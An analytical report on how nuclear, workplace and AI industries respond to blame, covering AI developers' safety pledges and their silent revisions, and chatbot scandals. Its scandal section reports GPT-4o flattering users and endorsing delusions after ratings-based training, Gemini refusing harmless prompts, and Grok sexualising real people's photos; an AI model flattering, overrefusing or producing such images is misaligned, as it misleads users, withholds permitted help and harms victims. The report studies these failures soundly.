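In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to those of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By December the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had realised that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history, takes its title from this shared risk and describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

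INPO inspects each site about every two years. The oil spill commission, which studied INPO as a possible model for drilling companies, describes teams of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and a week or two writing and reviewing their report. The team looks at how people work, including how operators perform in a simulator. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to tick boxes.

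INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the companies' chief executives and shows them all the grades. An executive whose site got a 4 has to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though when the commission reported, INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. The commission says the meeting is not meant to shame anyone, but it must be uncomfortable for some. It also satisfies most of the conditions under which accountability improves thinking, according to Lerner and Tetlock's review. Executives know beforehand that they will have to answer for their plants, and their audience understands the business.

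INPO never makes the grades public. It tells other plants what went wrong, but removes the name of the site. Members must also keep INPO's reports confidential and avoid using them in lawsuits, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which INPO helped to write. Confidentiality makes it easier for a plant to admit a mistake, but it also means that outsiders have to take much of INPO's work on trust, and companies that share a reputation have reasons to keep quiet. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

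INPO can penalize companies as well as embarrass people. If a company ignores it, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. Suspension would threaten the company's insurance, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, sells policies only to INPO members. INPO also sends NEIL its inspection reports, which Trout says affect what each company pays.

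INPO is backed by a regulator, the NRC, that can revoke a plant's licence. If INPO finds a violation of federal rules, it must make sure the NRC learns of it. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Trout, drawing on Rees, describes how INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by leaking damning information to the NRC.

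### How much credit INPO deserves

No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, but meltdowns were rare before then too, so this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it sounds. By the time of the oil spill commission's report, 80–90% of sites had one of INPO's two best grades, but INPO awards the grades itself.

INPO also has no non-members to compare its members with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. Many companies did not join Responsible Care, so researchers could compare them with members and show that it failed. INPO may have worked far better, but researchers can't use the same comparison to show it.

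Government regulation is the most obvious rival explanation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Engineering Inspections* (2017) calls effective, independent oversight the public's "best and most reliable protection" against declining safety at nuclear plants. The blogger Jack Devanney disagrees. He dismisses the NRC's inspectors as paper-pushers and praises INPO's as experienced operators who know where to look. Neither source has a way to separate the NRC's effect on safety from INPO's. Rees adds that government regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, which would have made safety easier to afford and lessons easier to share.

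Insurance alone doesn't explain INPO's creation. Devanney argues that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, had in effect made nuclear companies insure one another, and that they realized this after Three Mile Island. However, Trout notes that the arrangement dated from 1975 and that companies would pay into it only after an accident. For four years it led to no mutual insurer and no peer inspections. Three Mile Island also had an outside liability insurer, which didn't prevent the accident.

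INPO's interventions with the NRC make it likely that it removed some dangers that would otherwise have remained. How many is anyone's guess.

### What one press release achieved

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depends on privacy when it presses nuclear companies to improve safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried publicity in 2009, when it began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious safety violations. It sent them to local newspapers, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

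In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) tested whether other employers took notice. OSHA generally issued a press release if the penalty reached a cutoff, which Johnson (2022) gives as $40,000. Johnson compared what followed penalties just above the cutoff with what followed penalties just below it, much as Amengual and Distelhorst did with Gap's pass mark.

After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, other workplaces followed the rules better and had fewer injuries. Talking Biz News reported a 73% improvement in compliance. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement.

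This is strong evidence that shaming can deter by itself. The employers who improved had not received the fine, and the size of the fine hardly differed on either side of the cutoff. But a federal inspector had established the facts behind every release, so the publicity added to the effect of inspections rather than replacing them. Each release also named one workplace, whereas after Bhopal the public blamed careful and careless chemical companies alike, so a company had little to gain by being careful.

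Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved because they feared costly responses from their workers. The American Economic Association cautions that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect. The effect may also be weaker for AI developers, because their models mostly harm users and strangers rather than staff. Workers who read about a dangerous factory are often the people it could injure, and they can put pressure on their employer. An AI developer's staff may still object to what its model does, but they are less likely to be the ones harmed.

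Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, raised another objection in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. He said an employer with one large penalty got a press release while one with 100 lesser violations and a $5,000 penalty got none, and he asked which had the bigger safety problem. He also doubted that the effect would last.

### Sanctions, inspectors and a regulator

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | OSHA's press releases |
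|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | The company itself | Experienced staff, many from other plants | Government inspectors |
| Who learns the result? | The trade association | The industry's chief executives, the insurer and sometimes the NRC | Anyone who reads the news |
| What happens to a poor performer? | Offers of help | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, possible shutdown | A fine and bad publicity |
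| What did it achieve? | No measurable cut in pollution | Probably safer plants, but no comparison group | Better compliance and fewer injuries elsewhere |

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has well-informed inspectors, but they come from the industry, so independent oversight has to come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A trade association can't easily take the commission's place, partly because competition law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

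Electric utilities, some of which run nuclear plants, opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations and offered a voluntary plan for managing it, and the federal environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash, according to the oil spill commission. Companies in the same industry were evidently less careful where no regulator could close them down, though one failure doesn't prove that regulation would have prevented it.

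### Could insurance do the same for AI?

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that frontier developers resemble nuclear operators because there are few of them, the worst accidents they might cause are rare and hard to predict, and one such accident could turn the public against the whole industry. Even well-intentioned developers could cause one, because the more developers decide separately whether a model is safe to release, the more likely it is that one of them misjudges it.

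AI developers' reputations are less closely tied for everyday faults. Customers can compare how often chatbots make things up, and a developer may even gain from a rival's scandal. Developers also compete much harder than nuclear companies did, so sharing a lesson with a rival may lose them sales. Trout sees the beginnings of cooperation in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. AI companies issued joint statements in 2026, but issuing a statement doesn't involve one company's engineers inspecting another's models. American developers also don't need an operating licence like those the NRC can revoke.

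Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure, but it can also make a company careless, since someone else will pay for the damage. Insurers counter this moral hazard by inspecting customers, charging risky ones more, refusing to cover some, or paying for safety research. Trout finds that mutuals tend to do this best, because their policyholders own them and keep what they save by preventing accidents.

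AI developers have no such mutual, and ordinary policies almost certainly exclude the worst risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The largest developers can insure themselves through a captive, which is a subsidiary that covers only its parent. A captive has little reason to challenge its parent. Trout took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet and Microsoft could easily have paid a sudden claim of that size in 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise more money, and Trout was unsure how their investors would react. Richer developers have more to lose in court, but they also have less need for an insurer that might make demands of them.

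Trout therefore proposes that governments require the leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and forbid them to use captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer they would own jointly. If they didn't, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly. Engineers on loan from the developers could help the mutual judge risks, much as nuclear staff help INPO.

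The main difficulty is setting the price of insurance. Trout's review of cyberattacks, pandemics, terrorism and nuclear accidents suggests that insurers handle dangers they have anticipated fairly well, even with little data, but handle unanticipated ones badly. Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid blame. Trout cites cybersecurity research which found that insurers hire lawyers who bury damning information, and an insurer that did this for an AI developer would be paying for cosmetic caution.

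## Published safety promises and what happened to them

AI developers have responded to worry about their models much as shamed brands did, by publishing written promises. These promises are convenient to study because anyone who has kept the old text can compare it with what the company later did or promised instead.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the White House secured eight public commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside their companies test their models for dangers, to protect the models' weights from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. The White House set no penalty for breaking a commitment and no procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

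*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators of whether they met the commitments, using evidence from each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

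These scores are out of date, and even at the time they measured disclosure rather than safety. A zero for protecting model weights meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence of protection, not that the company had left its weights unprotected. A developer may be prudent to say little about how it guards its weights, because the details could help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the commitment barely applied to them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything.

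The low security score is still a problem for anyone who hopes public promises will hold companies to account, because outsiders could not tell a company that guarded its weights well from one that neglected its promise to do so. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether a company with a high score had done anything it would not have done anyway.

### How much the safety frameworks promise

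After a summit on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks. These look more specific than the White House commitments.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have promised much more by adopting commitments their peers had already made.

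Vague wording was one of the main weaknesses. Most developers wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", and a company could hardly break such promises. Every developer also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, so an outsider who disagreed with a decision to release a model would have had little in writing to cite.

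### Changes that developers did not mention

A developer can also rewrite its framework, and readers may not notice. To measure how often this happens, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the published frameworks of 12 developers, seven of which had issued more than one version, and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the developer would test, which result would trigger action, or how firmly the developer bound itself, as when "may" replaced "will". Changes such as renumbering a section did not count.

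Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. The developer might have announced the change, mentioned the general area without making clear what had changed or in which direction, or left it out. Call the numbers of changes in these groups A, P and S, and their total M. The silent revision rate then has two versions:

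strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

For eight of the twelve pairs, the developer had published an account of its revisions. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which developers had announced 140, mentioned 134 vaguely and omitted 118. Counting the vague mentions as omissions gives the strict omission rate of 64% (252/392), and counting them as disclosures gives the lenient rate of 30% (118/392). The other four pairs all belonged to xAI, which had published no account of its revisions.

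Microsoft used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. It described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence", which was true but did not tell readers that the reviews would be less frequent. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly as AI progress at about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. It replaced this with progress faster than "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access for testing its models, and kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

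Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict reading, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Both findings are less damning than they first appear. The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments that developers added. Counting those as changes would lower it to 48%, though a new commitment is not necessarily a demanding one. The gap in openness nearly disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the general area of a weakening as of a strengthening, but less likely to say plainly that they had weakened something. This looks more like vagueness than concealment. Zhu does not infer intent and suggests that changelog writers may simply be more enthusiastic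 about what they have added, although the pattern also fits decoupling.

The study has other limits. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Versions of Anthropic's Claude helped with the first pass and did all the reliability checks, so Claude was used to assess Anthropic's own policy as well as its competitors'. The models' codings often differed from Zhu's on whether a developer had announced a change or only hinted at it, a distinction that directly affects the strict rate. On a sample of 50 commitments, two of the models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. Zhu also had no other kind of standard for comparison, so the 64% rate would not be unusual if banks or airlines revise their safety policies just as quietly.

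### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy contained 86 material changes, more than any other revision in Zhu's study, and ended a pledge that many people had thought binding. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), began by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It set a level of protection for each level of ability. If a model in training turned out to be too capable for Anthropic's security, Anthropic would pause the training until the security was adequate. The policy also included a promise to delete a model's weights.

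Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains either promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to keep its existing protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop the best-equipped state hackers has moved to its industry recommendations. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

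Anthropic's main reason is competition. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This goes further than the chemical industry's free-riding problem. A chemical company that took precautions alone at least made its own plants safer, but Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses alone could make the world more dangerous. The argument may be right, but presumably every developer considers itself more responsible than its rivals, so every developer could make it.

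Anthropic's commitment had been weaker than it seemed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, makes a similar point in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. Others maintain that the original pledge was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic received credit for more than two years for a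 promise it had not quite made, and Williams and Freund note that it failed to correct the impression.

The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. Admitting that a model had reached the next threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to find that the model fell just short.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It also promises a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but not binding. Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but warmed to it, because they would rather a company were honest about what it will do than leave in place a promise it would not honour. They still see drawbacks. An actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the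 danger serious, whereas a report that finds the risk too high and justifies releasing the model anyway would attract much less attention. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

The critic Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describes Anthropic's new position as a promise not to release potentially unsafe models unless someone else does so first. He also relays Anthropic's list of what the policy achieved. Anthropic put in place the safeguards it had promised for its more dangerous models, and it believes its example led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. Anthropic calls the policy a "forcing function", meaning a public deadline got people across the company to finish work they might otherwise have put off. This is the best evidence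 that a published promise produced real safety work at an AI developer, though it comes from the developer itself.

Anthropic kept only the promises it had already found a way to meet. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky as saying that even those took great effort, and that no one can currently achieve the highest level of security. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals overtook it. The company therefore never had to pause under its pledge, and it withdrew the pledge when it began to look as though it might have to.

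Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its pledge to pause. Its account of the revision was more than 14,000 words, by far the longest in Zhu's study. Yet of the 86 material changes, Anthropic announced 28, mentioned 31 vaguely and omitted 27. For instance, it did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might require stronger safeguards. Journalists and critics were much more likely to ask about the pause than about the list.

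### The other pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections, and OpenAI listed this in its changelog. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows it to consider how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' models. The previous version did not allow this. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the commitments to pause it made in earlier versions.

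Meta also announced a change to its promise, but of a different kind. In 2025 it said it would not release a model that could significantly help someone bring about a catastrophe. In April 2026 it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", so it may now release such a model if it has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The public is no worse off unless the safeguards fail, in which case people are exposed to a model that Meta would previously have withheld.

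Safety promises that make allowances for competitors can let total risk grow even if every developer keeps them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer promises to release a model only if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. After five releases that each add the full 10%, the total risk is 1.1⁵, or about 1.6 times its original level. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way.

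While loosening their own pledges, the companies became more willing to discuss a joint pause. In June 2026, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most capable models. Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each company would stop only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

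A developer would make this offer if it sincerely believed in the collective action problem, but also if it wanted to look responsible without giving anything up. Its lobbying is better evidence of its motive, because only governments can easily bind every developer at once. The institute's reviewers describe Anthropic's engagement with policy as generally positive and Google as largely uncooperative, and they say OpenAI opposed California's law on frontier AI. Williams and Freund think that even Anthropic does less to promote regulation than its own argument requires.

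### Grading the companies

Companies can rewrite their promises, but outsiders can still try to embarrass those whose promises are weak. The Future of Life Institute aims to do this with its index, which it publishes about twice a year. The index's two-page summary describes its purpose as "creating reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents. It also sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in their areas of expertise, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the overall July scores, out of a maximum of 4.3, with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety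 Index* (2025), published in December. It also shows the July grades for two of the areas.

| | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D−) | D | F |
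| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D−) | D | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | D− | F |

Existential safety means preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and might escape human control. According to the Future of Life Institute's web page, no company scored above C− in this area, but the scorecard in the full report shows none above D+.

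Every company scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety, and the three leaders scored much higher. We would expect this gap if pressure mainly rewards visible work. Another, simpler explanation is that any company can publish a document, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of an AI more capable than its makers. The reviewers also relied largely on what companies disclosed, so a developer with excellent internal controls that disclosed little about them would have received a poor grade. The institute acknowledges that it cannot assess, for example, how much a company spends on protecting its weights.

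The index partly reflects the institute's own views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. A company's mark for information sharing depends partly on whether it answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for the time being. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them.

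The institute's scores don't suggest that companies in general are responding to the embarrassment. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and cited the growing number that take part as a sign that they care. But answering a questionnaire is a small step, and xAI, which had taken part before, did not answer this one. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower in July than in December. Most of the falls were tiny, and OpenAI lost its C+ over 0.03 points. The institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which could have lowered scores without any company behaving worse. Only Meta improved, after publishing a more detailed framework.

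The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers on how much they disclose about their models. Researchers at Stanford published the first edition in October 2023 and the second in May 2024, and developers' scores improved between them. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that transparency declined in 2025, and its co-chairs write more generally that "frontier labs are disclosing less".

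Ranking companies may have produced some disclosure, at least for a while. There was no unranked group for comparison, so even the early improvement might have had another cause, and tougher competition could explain the later decline. In Cambodia, publishing factories' inspection results seems to have improved compliance, but exporters there had to admit the inspectors. AI developers with a poor transparency score can disclose more, or they can decide that keeping information from their rivals matters more than the score.

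### What the law requires when a framework changes

California and the European Union have begun to turn these voluntary documents into legal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

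Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must assess their safety frameworks at least once a year and send every update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing, because a developer can justify a revision, or describe it in general terms, without listing the commitments it has weakened. The strict silent revision rate was 60% across the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% across the five completed after it. These rates give no sign that the law helped, though eight revisions are too few to show that it made no difference.

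Zhu would require developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would meet most of that requirement and takes little work to produce. Anthropic publishes one with most of its revisions, but did not for version 3.0. The marked-up copy for the next version, 3.1, showed all five material changes. On the strict reading, someone who read only the changelog and version notes would have missed two of them. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, with a changelog that covers four versions. But it has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document, so nobody can check the changelog against the text.

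Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks could encourage them to publish frameworks that promise very little. Zhu's figures do not show this happening so far. Before SB 53 took effect, 78% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards.

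## Chatbot scandals: repairs, restrictions and refusals

Developers have responded to chatbot scandals in four main ways. Switching off a feature stops the harm at once but also removes the feature's good uses. Filters block certain requests or answers without changing the model. Developers can also retrain the model to change its behavior, or change how they approve releases to stop faulty models from reaching the public. Anyone with an account can try the product and notice within minutes that a feature is missing, but users have to take a new approval process largely on trust.

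Google, OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI each ran the product that embarrassed them and built the model behind it, so if blame leads to specific repairs anywhere, it should do so in these cases.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini shared historical pictures it had generated that gave people implausible ethnicities and often left out white people. The pictures went viral, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people that same week, three weeks after launching the feature, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

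The pictures were inaccurate and offended people, but nobody was in physical danger. They resulted partly from Google's attempts to avoid a different kind of embarrassing picture. Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to look alike. It had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some "very anodyne prompts".

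Switching the feature off ended the problem but also blocked every harmless use of the feature. Google began to restore it in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first only for paying subscribers.

### ChatGPT's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's weekly users as about 500 million, but nobody knows how many of them took bad advice from it that weekend.

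OpenAI acted quickly. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cause in unusual detail. During training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

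Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. Afterwards it promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements looked good.

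The programmer Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure, so public criticism may have improved what OpenAI disclosed. The new approval rule could prevent many bad updates, while restoring the old model dealt with only one. However, outsiders can't see how OpenAI applies the rule, and the company's internal testing failed again in 2026, in a different way.

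### Teenagers in crisis

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

If both figures are right, the system repeatedly detected the danger and gave the standard response, which was not enough. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. A journalist or parent who tests a chatbot with one alarming question would therefore see the safeguards when they are most reliable.

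At the end of September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to their child's, set hours when the child couldn't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, got around the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, which could close that gap for some teenagers. In August it added ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

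OpenAI also changed the model. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 clinicians. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the retrained model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. The report also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week at 800 million users. Most of them were presumably in distress for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, but even a small share of bad answers would affect many people.

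Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. It added warnings and other safeguards, and a year after the lawsuit it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. Teenagers who had used the chat safely also lost access, and some have probably moved to other chatbots.

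Age checks and bans fit the prediction that blame leads to broad restrictions when the danger depends on who the user is. OpenAI's retraining was more precise because it changed what the model says to someone in distress without barring anyone from using it. But OpenAI's figures describe the model's answers, so we can't tell from them whether fewer teenagers came to harm.

### Grok's sexualised images

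In the summer of 2025, xAI added an image generator to its chatbot Grok, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Around the end of the year, people began using Grok on the social network X to undress women in photographs. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The group used an AI tool to classify a sample and did not separate altered photographs of real people from invented pictures. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

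xAI's first measure, on 9 January 2026, was to require a paid subscription for making images with Grok on X. The separate Grok app still made them for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A paywall probably reduced the number of images, since fewer people will pay, and it made users easier to identify. It also let xAI earn money from the feature that had caused the scandal. On 14 January, X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported.

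Nine Reuters journalists then uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok to sexualise them. According to dev.ua's *Despite Musk's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 cases it did so despite a warning that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 after the journalist said the pictures would humiliate the person. Some restrictions may not yet have taken effect, but Grok still complied with 29 of 43 requests in a second round in late January. The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance. Reuters gave the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined, so a working safeguard was possible.

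By then, Grok's public account on X was no longer producing "the same flood" of images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. That mattered to victims, because a humiliating picture does more damage in public. But the improvement was largest where journalists and regulators were most likely to look.

Other checks are harder to interpret. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of the user-generated Grok content it examined in mid-January. xAI openly offered adult images, so the finding doesn't show how many of the images depicted real people who had not consented. Researchers also had trouble getting data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, and that the problem on X extended well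 beyond Grok.

### The five tests

| | Kind of measure | Out of public view? | Costly? | Can outsiders check it? | Did it last? | Did the harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pause on images of people | Feature switched off | No | Yes, six months without the feature | Yes | Until Google had a new model | Yes |
| OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o | Training change reversed | No | Little | Yes | Long enough to remove the update | Probably |
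| OpenAI's rule on blocking releases | Approval process | Yes | Possibly, through delays | Barely | Unclear | Unknown |
| OpenAI's parental controls | Restrictions and alerts | No | Some | Yes | Yes, with additions in 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's training for crises | Training | Mostly | Yes, in expert time | Partly | Unclear | Better answers in its own tests |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | Feature switched off | No | Yes, in young users | Partly | Unclear | Unknown |
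| xAI's limits on undressing people | Filter and restrictions | No | Some | Yes | Unclear | In public, yes; in private, little |

Google's pause has the clearest result because the harm came from a feature people could do without. Nobody can switch off ChatGPT's ability to discuss despair, and trying to would be cruel to people who have nobody else to talk to. Better training and stricter approval might help most in such conversations, but they are also the hardest measures for outsiders to check.

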